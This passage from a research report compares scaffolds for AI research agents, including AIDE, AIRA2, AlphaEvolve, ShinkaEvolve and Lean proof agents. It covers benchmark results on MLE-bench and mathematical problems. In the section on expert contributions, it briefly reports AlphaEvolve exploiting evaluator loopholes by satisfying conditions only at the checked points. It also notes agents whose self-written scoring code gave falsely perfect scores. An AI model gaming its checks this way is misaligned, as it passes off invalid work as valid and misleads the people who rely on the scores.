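The function f is a coding operator, meaning a prompt for one kind of step, and AIDE has three, for drafting, debugging and improving. In the bicycle competition, AIDE would first run the drafting operator several times to get different starting points, perhaps a linear model, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. If the neural network crashed, the debugging operator would give the model the error message and ask for a repair. Once every broken script had been fixed or had reached its repair limit, the improving operator would take the best working script and ask for one change, such as a new feature for public holidays,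 so that the effect of each change is clear, as in TrainExplorer. At the end, AIDE submits the script with the highest validation score.

*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a version of the rule in which AIDE chooses at random between repairing a broken script and improving a working one. In Chan and colleagues' runs, AIDE instead always chose repair when it could, and allowed chains of up to 20 repairs.

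AIDE gives its model only one script and a summary at each step, so a long run doesn't overflow the context window. But the model has to write each script in one go, without first looking at some of the data or trying out a few lines.

On MLE-bench Lite, Jiang and colleagues report a medal rate of 7.6% for o1-preview alone and 36.4% with AIDE. The share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. AIDE also lets the model run and repair code and gives it hours of further attempts, so the gain reflects much more than organising the attempts in a tree.

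AIDE's record also depends on the choice of competitions. Its developers reported that it beat the median human entrant in half of 16 competitions, all of which used tabular data. Chan and colleagues estimated that the models available at the time would have beaten the median entrant in only about 10% of the competitions in their own set.

### Search policy and operators

A system such as AIDE can fail because it picks the wrong script to work on or because it revises the script badly. The Meta study *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) separated these causes by combining different search policies with different sets of operators.

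They compared evolutionary search with two other policies. Greedy search, as in AIDE, always improves the best script so far. Monte Carlo tree search also returns to branches that it has explored less. In its standard form, it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score found along that branch, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. A branch with mediocre scores but few visits can therefore still get a turn. According to *FML-bench* (2026), Meta's version rescales the scores of each task before averaging them, so that the same c works for metrics with very different ranges.

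With AIDE's original operators, the more elaborate search policies did no better than greedy search. The researchers then wrote new operators, which vary how complex a solution they ask for, limit which earlier attempts the model sees, and prompt it to reason in a more structured way. The new operators raised the medal rate of greedy search on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 45.5%. With the same operators, evolutionary search reached 47.3% and Monte Carlo tree search 47.7%. Better operators thus accounted for about six of the eight points gained, and the choice of policy for about two.

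### Submitting the wrong solution

The same study found that the systems often did not submit the best solution they had written. When the researchers chose each run's final submission by its test score, which an agent never sees, instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Chan and colleagues saw the same problem in long AIDE runs, where the number of medals sometimes fell over time because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

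*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cause was overfitting, in which a system that tries hundreds of variants against the same validation data ends up with one that suits only those data. The paper instead attributes the problem to unreliable scoring. In earlier systems, the agent split the data itself, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own result, so two scripts might have been scored on different data, or one of them by faulty code. The paper describes a bug that produced a perfect validation score whatever the data.

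Random noise in the scores does less harm than it seems to. If every candidate's score contains the same amount of random error, the candidate with the highest score is still the best guess, and adding candidates does not make the choice worse. A faulty score does much more damage, because a script with a falsely perfect score beats every correctly scored script, and the search then spends its remaining time revising that script.

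Their system, AIRA2, uses a separate program for scoring instead of leaving it to the agent. It splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agent never sees the labels in the last two parts. Test results kept improving over time when submissions were chosen by the score that guided the search, and choosing by the 10% reserved for the final choice was only marginally better. If overfitting had been the main problem, choosing by the search score should have given worse and worse results. The researchers add that true overfitting may still become a problem with more computing.

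AIRA2 uses evolutionary search and runs eight agents at a time, each on its own Nvidia H200, a much more powerful GPU than the A10. When an agent is free, it receives one earlier program to revise, or sometimes two to combine. Better programs are more likely to be chosen. With the paper's settings and ten programs to choose from, the best has a 45% chance and the second best 27%. The agent can then inspect data, run small experiments and fix errors before it submits a new program.

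Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one component at a time, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model throughout. They used 30 of the competitions, mostly of medium difficulty, with three runs of each. The scores below are average percentile ranks, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard:

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
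| Operators that write code in one go | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Reliable scoring made the largest difference of the three design choices. It added 15 points at 24 hours, compared with about 8 for evolution and 3 for operators that can experiment. Each score has a standard error of around 3.5 points, so the effect of the operators is uncertain. The earlier Meta study had found that operators mattered more than the search policy, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy evaluation distorted its finding about search, since a better policy can't help much if the scores that guide it are wrong.

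### One long attempt or many short ones

A fixed budget of time T can pay for one attempt of length T or k attempts of length T/k. Let p(t) be the chance that a single attempt of length t succeeds. By the pass@k formula, at least one of the k shorter attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p(T/k))^k

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of winning a medal in 12 hours. Two independent 12-hour attempts then have a 51% chance of at least one medal, so a single 24-hour attempt is better only if its chance is above 51%. Splitting the time suits agents that make most of their progress early and then get stuck, while one long attempt is better for work in which later steps build on earlier ones.

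Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of six AIDE attempts earned a medal. By this measure, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's with one attempt. With eight attempts, o1-preview reached 34.1%. If GPT-4o had an 8.7% chance in every competition, it would have reached 42% in six attempts, so it evidently won some competitions repeatedly and had almost no chance in most of the others.

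GPT-4o also had a single attempt of 100 hours, and its medal rate was 11.8%. Four separate 24-hour attempts take about the same time. Their exact result isn't reported, but each further attempt adds no more than the one before, so if one attempt gives 8.7% and six give 17.0%, four must give at least 13.7%. That favours splitting the budget, but the 13.7% counts a medal earned by any of the four submissions. An agent that had to pick one by its validation score would lose some or all of the advantage.

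The experiments with AIRA2 avoid this problem, because the system had to choose its own submission in every set-up. In the version without evolution, eight agents each repeatedly produced a solution from scratch, with no memory of their earlier ones. The system then submitted the solution with the best score on the unseen validation data. This version was 5 points behind the full system after three hours and 11 points behind after 72 hours. Between 24 and 72 hours it gained only about one point. It levelled off at roughly the score that one GPU with evolution reached in the same time, so the other seven GPUs gave it more speed but no better final result.

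This is nearly a matched comparison, because the model, tasks, hardware and hours were the same. It shows that the search system's benefit comes from more than just making more attempts. In a short run, though, independent attempts gave most of the benefit.

Splitting the computing among several agents helped when they shared their results. With 24 GPU-hours in total, eight GPUs running for three hours scored 3.1 points higher than one GPU running for 24 hours. At 144 GPU-hours, the difference was 7.5 points. With one worker, the search explores fewer approaches at once and is more likely to get stuck on an unproductive one.

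### Agents against human experts

The length of the test can also affect whether people or agents appear better at research. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven tasks in AI research and development, such as making a GPU kernel (a small, performance-critical program) run faster or fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Experts from AI companies and universities attempted the same tasks. METR framed each task as a score to improve, so AIDE could search for solutions.

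Jiang and colleagues reproduce METR's results for o1-preview with AIDE. The agent's average score was ahead of the human experts' within six hours, but the humans caught up with more time, so the outcome of the comparison depended on the time limit. The agent could write and test code much faster, so it ran many more experiments early on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AIDE's greedy policy later held it back, because always improving the best script can leave the search stuck with an approach that can't be improved further.

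The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. On the kernel task, AIDE found a faster solution than any of nine experts managed within 64 hours. Search systems do best on tasks like this one, where solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. AIDE did badly on tasks with larger codebases and on those where one improvement took several steps. When the task was to build an agent that solves programming problems in Rust, it kept making small repairs instead of trying a new strategy. AIDE has the model write one script at a time, which is poorly suited to that kind of work, so the low score there may understate what o1-preview could have done.

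### Medal rates in 2026

o1-preview with AIDE, the best combination in 2024, won medals in about 17% of attempts. In the April 2026 version of the public leaderboard, from OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page, the highest rate is 77.8%, for a system called Disarray that uses four models from three companies. Its developers state that it makes use of leaked test labels. In one competition about requests for free pizza, for instance, a data field gives away whether the request succeeded. OpenAI has put off fixing such faults so that existing scores remain comparable. The best entries without known leakage, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both score 61.3%.

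The table lists strong recent results from single attempts and the conditions for each. The figures for 22 and 30 competitions are not directly comparable with those for all 75, because the mix of difficulty differs.

| System | Model | Competitions | Time and hardware | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 12 h, 1 GPU | 61.3% |
| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 24 h, 1 GPU | 61.3% |
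| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 30 | 24 h, 1 GPU | 78.9% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 24 h, 8 GPUs | 72.2% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 24 h, 1 GPU | 64.4% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 24 h | 80.3% |

Even the choice of metric can change which agent ranks higher. AIRA2 has a higher average percentile rank than CobraAgent (81.5 against 72.7) and more than twice as many gold medals. But CobraAgent wins a medal of any kind more often, and it uses an eighth as many GPUs.

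Several other published figures look similar but measure something else. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists medals in 54 of 75 competitions, or 72%, but counts a competition if any of three runs earned a medal. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.7%, which is six of seven selected competitions, with one run each.

Knowledge from earlier work can also raise the medal rate. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions in a single pass without stored experience. It reached 77.3% after several phases in which it accumulated skills from its own runs, though this figure reflects more attempts as well as the stored skills. ML-Master 2.0, which scores 56.4% on all 75 competitions, prepared on 407 other Kaggle competitions, according to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026). Human competitors also learn from past competitions, but a new agent that starts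 with an empty directory has had no such preparation.

Among good search systems, the model now seems to matter more than the scaffold. Four of them, PiEvolve, MARS, MLEvolve and FM-Agent 2.0, had medal rates between 54.4% and 61.1% when run with Gemini 3 Pro and one GPU on the 30 competitions that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in AIRA2 raised its rate at 24 hours from 57.8% to 72.2%, a gain about twice the spread among those four systems. *MARS* (2026) reran the system from the earlier Meta study on the 15 hardest competitions, where the system's rate rose from 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

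Scores for current general agents are much rarer. The leaderboard has no entry for Claude Code or Codex CLI. *MLExpert* (2026) reports results for one model in both kinds of scaffold, with a limit of 12 hours and one H200. Nex-N2.5-mini, a small model with 35 billion parameters, won medals in 47.0% of Lite attempts in a scaffold built for these tasks and 36.4% in Claude Code.

That difference of 10.6 points is two to three competitions out of 22, so it is not very precise. It is at least as large as the gap in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 18.6% with AIDE and 12.1% with OpenHands on the same 22 competitions. General agents have improved a lot since then, but this model still won more medals with a specialised scaffold. Whether the same holds for the strongest models is unclear. They may be better at planning a long series of experiments on their own, or they may make better use of a search system,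 as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in AIRA2.

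## Evolutionary program search: AlphaEvolve and the simple baselines

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind that has produced new results in mathematics and computer science. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as an agent that "substantially enhances capabilities of state-of-the-art LLMs" (large language models). If that is right, testing models without such a system could badly understate what they can do in research.

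Checking the claim requires running the same models in a much simpler scaffold for the same money. Outsiders can't do this with AlphaEvolve because Google hasn't released its code. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made the comparison with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, and the simple scaffolds did about as well.

Most of the problems here come from mathematics, where the evaluator can compute a candidate's true score, so a system can keep the best candidate it has found. Agents in MLE-bench, by contrast, have to estimate their scores on held-out data and sometimes submit the wrong solution.

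### How AlphaEvolve works

The user gives AlphaEvolve an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts of the program that the system may change. The starting program has to run but can be very crude. The user can also supply advice, equations or whole papers. One problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator for this problem checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.

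AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. The scaffold draws one program from its database to improve, and several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's notes.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The scaffold applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can begin with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.
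5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The rule for choosing programs favours high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, to generate many candidates and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with checking one arrangement of circles. For many problems, AlphaEvolve therefore evolves programs that search for a good arrangement instead of programs that directly construct one. Each program is given the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call this search mode. A single call to the model can then produce a program that searches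 through millions of candidates. Much of the computing takes place outside the model, so model calls account for only part of the total cost.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to 4 × 4 matrices split into 2 × 2 blocks, and again to multiply the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

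Every method of this type corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, T, as a sum of R simple terms:

T = u_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ w_1 + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Each term requires one multiplication. The vector u_r defines a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix, and v_r does the same for the second matrix. The method multiplies these two sums, and w_r determines how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. Finding a faster method means finding a decomposition with fewer terms, that is, a smaller R.

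AlphaEvolve evolved the program that searches for the vectors, rather than the vectors themselves, starting from a standard optimiser that adjusts the vectors step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest R reached and the share of starts that reached it. The share could show progress even while R stayed the same. The evaluator also rounded the vectors' entries to whole or half numbers, so a success was an exact method and not a close approximation.

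The final program took 15 rounds of edits. Among other changes, the models added random noise to help the optimiser escape dead ends and a penalty that pushed the entries towards integers or half-integers. The program found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

This was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years. Earlier researchers had reached 47, but only for arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. Other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. The new method can, so its saving grows with each level of blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels, so the method needs (48/49)^5, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs.

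Researchers contributed a good deal to this result. They chose to express the problem through T, wrote the first optimiser and asked in the prompt for entries close to whole numbers. For some other matrix sizes they also added their own ideas to the starting program and got better results, but the 4 × 4 method came from the simple starting program.

### What happens without evolution

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and compared the results at equal shares of the computing budget on two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact number, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, up from the previous best of 592.

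On both problems, results got worse when the prompt gave no background or when the model always received the starting program instead of earlier results. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when the researchers used only the small model, allowed changes to only one function, or removed a feature that has a model write part of the prompt. They ran each set-up three times.

The version that always returns to the starting program makes nearly independent attempts, so its lower score shows that building on earlier programs helped. But no version chose earlier programs at random, so the test can't show whether AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing them also helped. Gideoni and colleagues later tested much the same question with a different system.

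### How much experts contribute

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. It always did much better when the user was an expert on the particular problem, and insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly.

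One of their experiments, on Nikodym sets, shows how little advice can be enough. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a q × q grid with its own finite arithmetic. For every point in the grid, the set must contain a whole line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points of the grid as possible. When q is a square number, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points.

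Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rose from roughly 94,000 without the hint to a million with it.

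The hint was a single sentence that gave a target but no method, so the system could already find these sets and the first run understated its ability. The hint closed a large elicitation gap within one elaborate scaffold. The paper doesn't report how often either result recurred, so part of the difference may be luck.

Experts also have to design the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes, such as satisfying a condition at every point the evaluator checked but violating it in between. A smoother score can also help. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which gave the search little guidance. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working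 out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. That is far longer than the few hours in the 67-problem study, so the effort must vary a lot between projects.

### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two scaffolds simple enough to fit in one file of Python.

Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs every resulting program and keeps the best result, which makes it best-of-k with an exact evaluator.

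Sequential sampling starts with 20 programs written in the same way. For each new program, the scaffold picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round and adds them and their results to the prompt. After ten rounds, the search starts over. The model can learn from earlier programs, but the scaffold doesn't select for good ones.

ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none. The researchers gave each system $20 of model calls per problem and the same short prompt, which contained almost no expert knowledge. All of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The baselines used only the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper ones, as it is designed to do. ShinkaEvolve wasn't competitive at its default settings, so the researchers adjusted some of them. Robert Lange,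 one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, helped with the runs.

They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each asks for a construction that pushes some number as low or as high as possible.

| Problem | Better | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
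| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
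| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling had almost the same average rank, 1.9 and 1.8, so the results support calling them equal but not calling sequential sampling better. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can write and run many programs at once.

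The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because testing all three systems cost more than $70 each time, so luck could have changed several results. In a separate test with the same short prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in only one of three runs, so its win on that problem was far from certain. It may also have been unlucky on other problems.

*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar margin for a more complex system, which keeps several populations of programs, passes good programs between them and evolves its prompts along with the programs. Given the same models and budgets as ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, CodeEvolve found the best solution of the three on six of nine problems. The researchers attribute its results to the way its components work together. These problems only partly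 overlap with the nine above, but there a scaffold without any selection also did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six. Beating ShinkaEvolve by this margin is therefore weak evidence that the extra components are needed.

### Hints made for one scaffold

ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt contains the best known result, 2.635, and a list of tips. The tips include placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones near the edges, and using particular optimisation tools. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the short prompt.

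Three runs with each prompt are very few. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the expert prompt would be among the four one time in five. The result still agrees with what Georgiev and colleagues observed in AlphaEvolve.

The same tips made the baselines worse, lowering independent sampling's score from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the tips to prevent mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, and that the baselines make different ones. Independent sampling did improve when the researchers gave it a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres. It then found ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 samples.

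A comparison is unfair if only one system gets the tips, but giving both systems the same tips can still favour the one they were written for. It would be fairer to let each team spend the same effort writing its own prompt, or to use a prompt with as little advice as possible, as Gideoni and colleagues did.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

All three systems matched AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has some distance from the origin beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances can't fall below a certain constant, and a good example function lowers the known upper bound on that constant.

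AlphaEvolve's version of the problem leaves only three numbers to choose, the coefficients of a particular kind of polynomial, so any competent method is likely to find the best choice. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation improved the record by almost 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search, which had improved it by 0.0002.

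The researchers also artificially narrowed three problems. For example, when they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, all the methods ended at 2.514. They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method, and that with enough money all methods can probably reach the same limit.

That conclusion fits problems that a search can exhaust, such as one with three free numbers, but it fits the kissing number problem poorly. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 balls and both baselines reached 438, although at least 593 are possible. The choice of search method, or the amount of search, could still make a large difference on such a problem.

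### Choosing scaffolds by noisy scores

Search systems can also design scaffolds. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS (an earlier system for designing agents) to design scaffolds to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. Each system kept the scaffold that scored highest on the 2024 competition, and the researchers tested it on the 2025 one.

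The chosen scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points between the two years. A simple majority vote, in which the model answers a question five or ten times and the scaffold submits the most common answer, lost only about five. The majority vote also scored higher on the 2025 test than every scaffold the systems had found. When the researchers evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, or about even odds.

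The systems had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. Each score came from only 90 results, three attempts at each of the 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that getting the standard deviation of a score down to half a point takes more than 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, it would then be at least 0.5 × √(60/3), or about 2.2 points. If a system tests 50 equally good scaffolds, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations, or five points, too high. This error and the five points that even majority voting lost on the later test together account for roughly the whole drop.

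This noise does less harm than the faulty scoring that AIRA2 corrected, but it wastes most of the search when the real differences between candidates are smaller than the noise.

As a remedy that needed little extra testing, the researchers tested every scaffold briefly, then retested the top fifth with more attempts. They compared these finalists by how often a single run of one would beat a single run of another. With this change, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any of the systems had before. That scaffold was still only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

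### Competitions and scheduling puzzles

Gideoni and colleagues also compared the baselines with AIDE on ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each system had Gemini 2.5 Pro, one GPU and 24 hours. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers gave both baselines a step that repairs a program until it works.

Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of ten competitions, and each won five medals. All five of sequential sampling's medals were silver or gold, while three of AIDE's were. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.9623 against 0.9620, and six wins out of ten is close to what chance would produce between equal systems. Independent sampling was clearly weaker. It beat AIDE in only two competitions and won three medals.

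This agrees with the tests of AIRA2, where independent attempts fell behind a system that built on earlier ones. Random choice among earlier working programs did as well as AIDE's greedy rule of returning to the best one, which is a new finding. But that rule is known to get stuck, so a better one might still beat random choice.

The last comparison used ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten optimisation problems so hard that programs have to look for a good solution rather than the best one. Each system wrote 50 programs per problem. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems, which surprised the researchers. If a baseline and ShinkaEvolve were equally good, the baseline would win on at least eight problems about 5.5% of the time.

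ShinkaEvolve had some disadvantages here. The researchers turned off the models from other companies that it normally uses, and an evolutionary search limited to 50 programs has little time to benefit from what it learns. ShinkaEvolve also sometimes edits part of a program, which may be less efficient over such a short run than writing a complete new one, as the baselines do. The result shows that ShinkaEvolve is a poor choice for a budget of 50 programs, but it is weak evidence about a budget of 5,000.

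### Where AlphaEvolve is still ahead

AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record on all nine mathematical problems in the table. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each beat it on four, and independent sampling on two. The comparison favours AlphaEvolve because the nine come from the roughly 20% of its problems on which it had set a new record. Still, its lead on some of them is wide. On the kissing number problem, it reached 593 balls from a simple starting point, while the best of the $20 runs reached 438.

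Part of that lead probably comes from a larger budget. Google hasn't published what AlphaEvolve spent on these problems, but Gideoni and colleagues assume it was much more than $20. Novikov and colleagues say they can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single new program. In the $20 tests, each program had at most five minutes.

Spending on model calls can't be the whole explanation. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve could beat the earlier record on the first autocorrelation inequality for a few dollars of model calls, using a cheap model over many runs. None of the three systems reached that record for $20. Search mode may account for the difference, since it gives each new program the best construction so far. Sequential sampling passes on programs and their scores, so a new program has to start its search from scratch. Longer evaluation times and prompts from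 experts may also have helped.

Someone could test this without Google's code by adding search mode to sequential sampling, giving each program more time and seeing whether the kissing number rises well above 438. If it did, AlphaEvolve's selection rules would deserve less of the credit and the set-up around them more.

The test would also need a good model, because more attempts can't always replace a better one. On the autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that a model costing 15 to 30 times less needed only about twice as many calls to get comparable results. On Nikodym sets, a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

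### Larger budgets and formal proofs

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets. They cite *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, in which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) spent hundreds of dollars per problem, and say the study showed that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve. The evidence supports a narrower claim.

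Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built agents that write proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step. Their basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that share nothing. Each copy edits a draft proof, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the copy leaves a note in the draft on what it has learned, and the next session continues from there.

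The full agent adds two components. One is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove statements in Lean, which the model can call to fill gaps in a draft. The other is an evolutionary database of drafts, modelled on AlphaEvolve's. A proof either compiles or doesn't, so unfinished drafts have no natural score. The scaffold therefore has a cheaper model compare drafts and converts the results into ratings like those used in chess.

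The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. When the researchers later ran the basic agent on those nine, it solved all of them.

The paper's main cost comparison covers six of the nine problems. On two of the hard ones, problems 125 and 138, the full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simpler agents. On the other four, it was about half as cost-efficient as they were. These figures leave out AlphaProof's computing costs, about $60 per problem, which the researchers found too small to change the overall result.

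This is not a full test of AlphaEvolve at a large budget, because the full agent borrowed AlphaEvolve's method but had no numerical score to improve, and AlphaEvolve works best when it has one. The basic agent also differs a lot from both baselines of Gideoni and colleagues. Each copy works on its own draft for many rounds with detailed compiler feedback, so its success is no evidence that one-shot sampling would work.

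The researchers ran the basic agent only on problems the full agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344, or might have needed far more attempts on problems nobody has solved yet. The study therefore can't show which agent would have solved more of the full list for the same total cost.

Other evidence suggests that evolution becomes more useful with a larger budget. AIRA2's lead over its version without evolution grew with longer runs, and the full agent's savings came on hard problems. The claim by Gideoni and colleagues may still hold for sequential sampling, which builds on earlier attempts, but none of these studies ran that method with hundreds of dollars per problem.

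The basic agent, a capable model in a plain loop with a tool for checking its work, is the closest system here to a general agent in a compute-only test. It reached the same nine results as the specialised scaffold but cost more on some of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues hadn't expected this, because simple loops did badly on competition problems when they planned the project. They credit the change partly to better models. The basic agent solved none of the nine when they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, and AlphaProof solved none on its own. A strong model was essential for these problems, and the evolutionary scaffold mainly affected the cost.

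### Search that also trains the model

Some search systems update the model's weights while they work on a problem. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. Using a single open model with 8 billion parameters, it improved the best known results for circle packing and the first autocorrelation inequality. AlphaEvolve had used much stronger models on both problems.

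The autocorrelation result is more impressive than the circle-packing result. Circle packing is now a weak test of a search system, since ShinkaEvolve, sequential sampling and CodeEvolve have all beaten AlphaEvolve's published figure. On the autocorrelation inequalities, CodeEvolve did much worse than both AlphaEvolve and ThetaEvolve.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, another system of this type, and reports significantly better results than ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget. The paper attributes the gain to a training goal suited to finding one excellent solution and to a simpler rule for choosing which earlier solutions to reuse.

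Because the weights change during the run, these results can't show how much a scaffold adds to a fixed model. *ThetaEvolve* reports that the improvement carries over to other problems, so some of it is now in the weights. Training during the search is a legitimate form of elicitation when estimating what a small model could be made to achieve, and a test that only runs the original weights would miss these gains. ThetaEvolve can also run without training, and comparing the two modes at equal compute separates the effect of training from that of search.

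## Open-ended research: general agents and purpose-built research systems

Most research has no automatic evaluator like the ones that guided the search systems in the last two sections. Experts have to judge whether a question is worth asking, whether the experiments answer it and whether the answer is new, which can take days for a single paper.

General agents have done badly on open-ended research so far. If this is because they lack a search system, compute-only tests understate what AI could do in research as a whole. Tests of general agents and of systems built for research give some evidence on this.

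### Six days on an unpublished question

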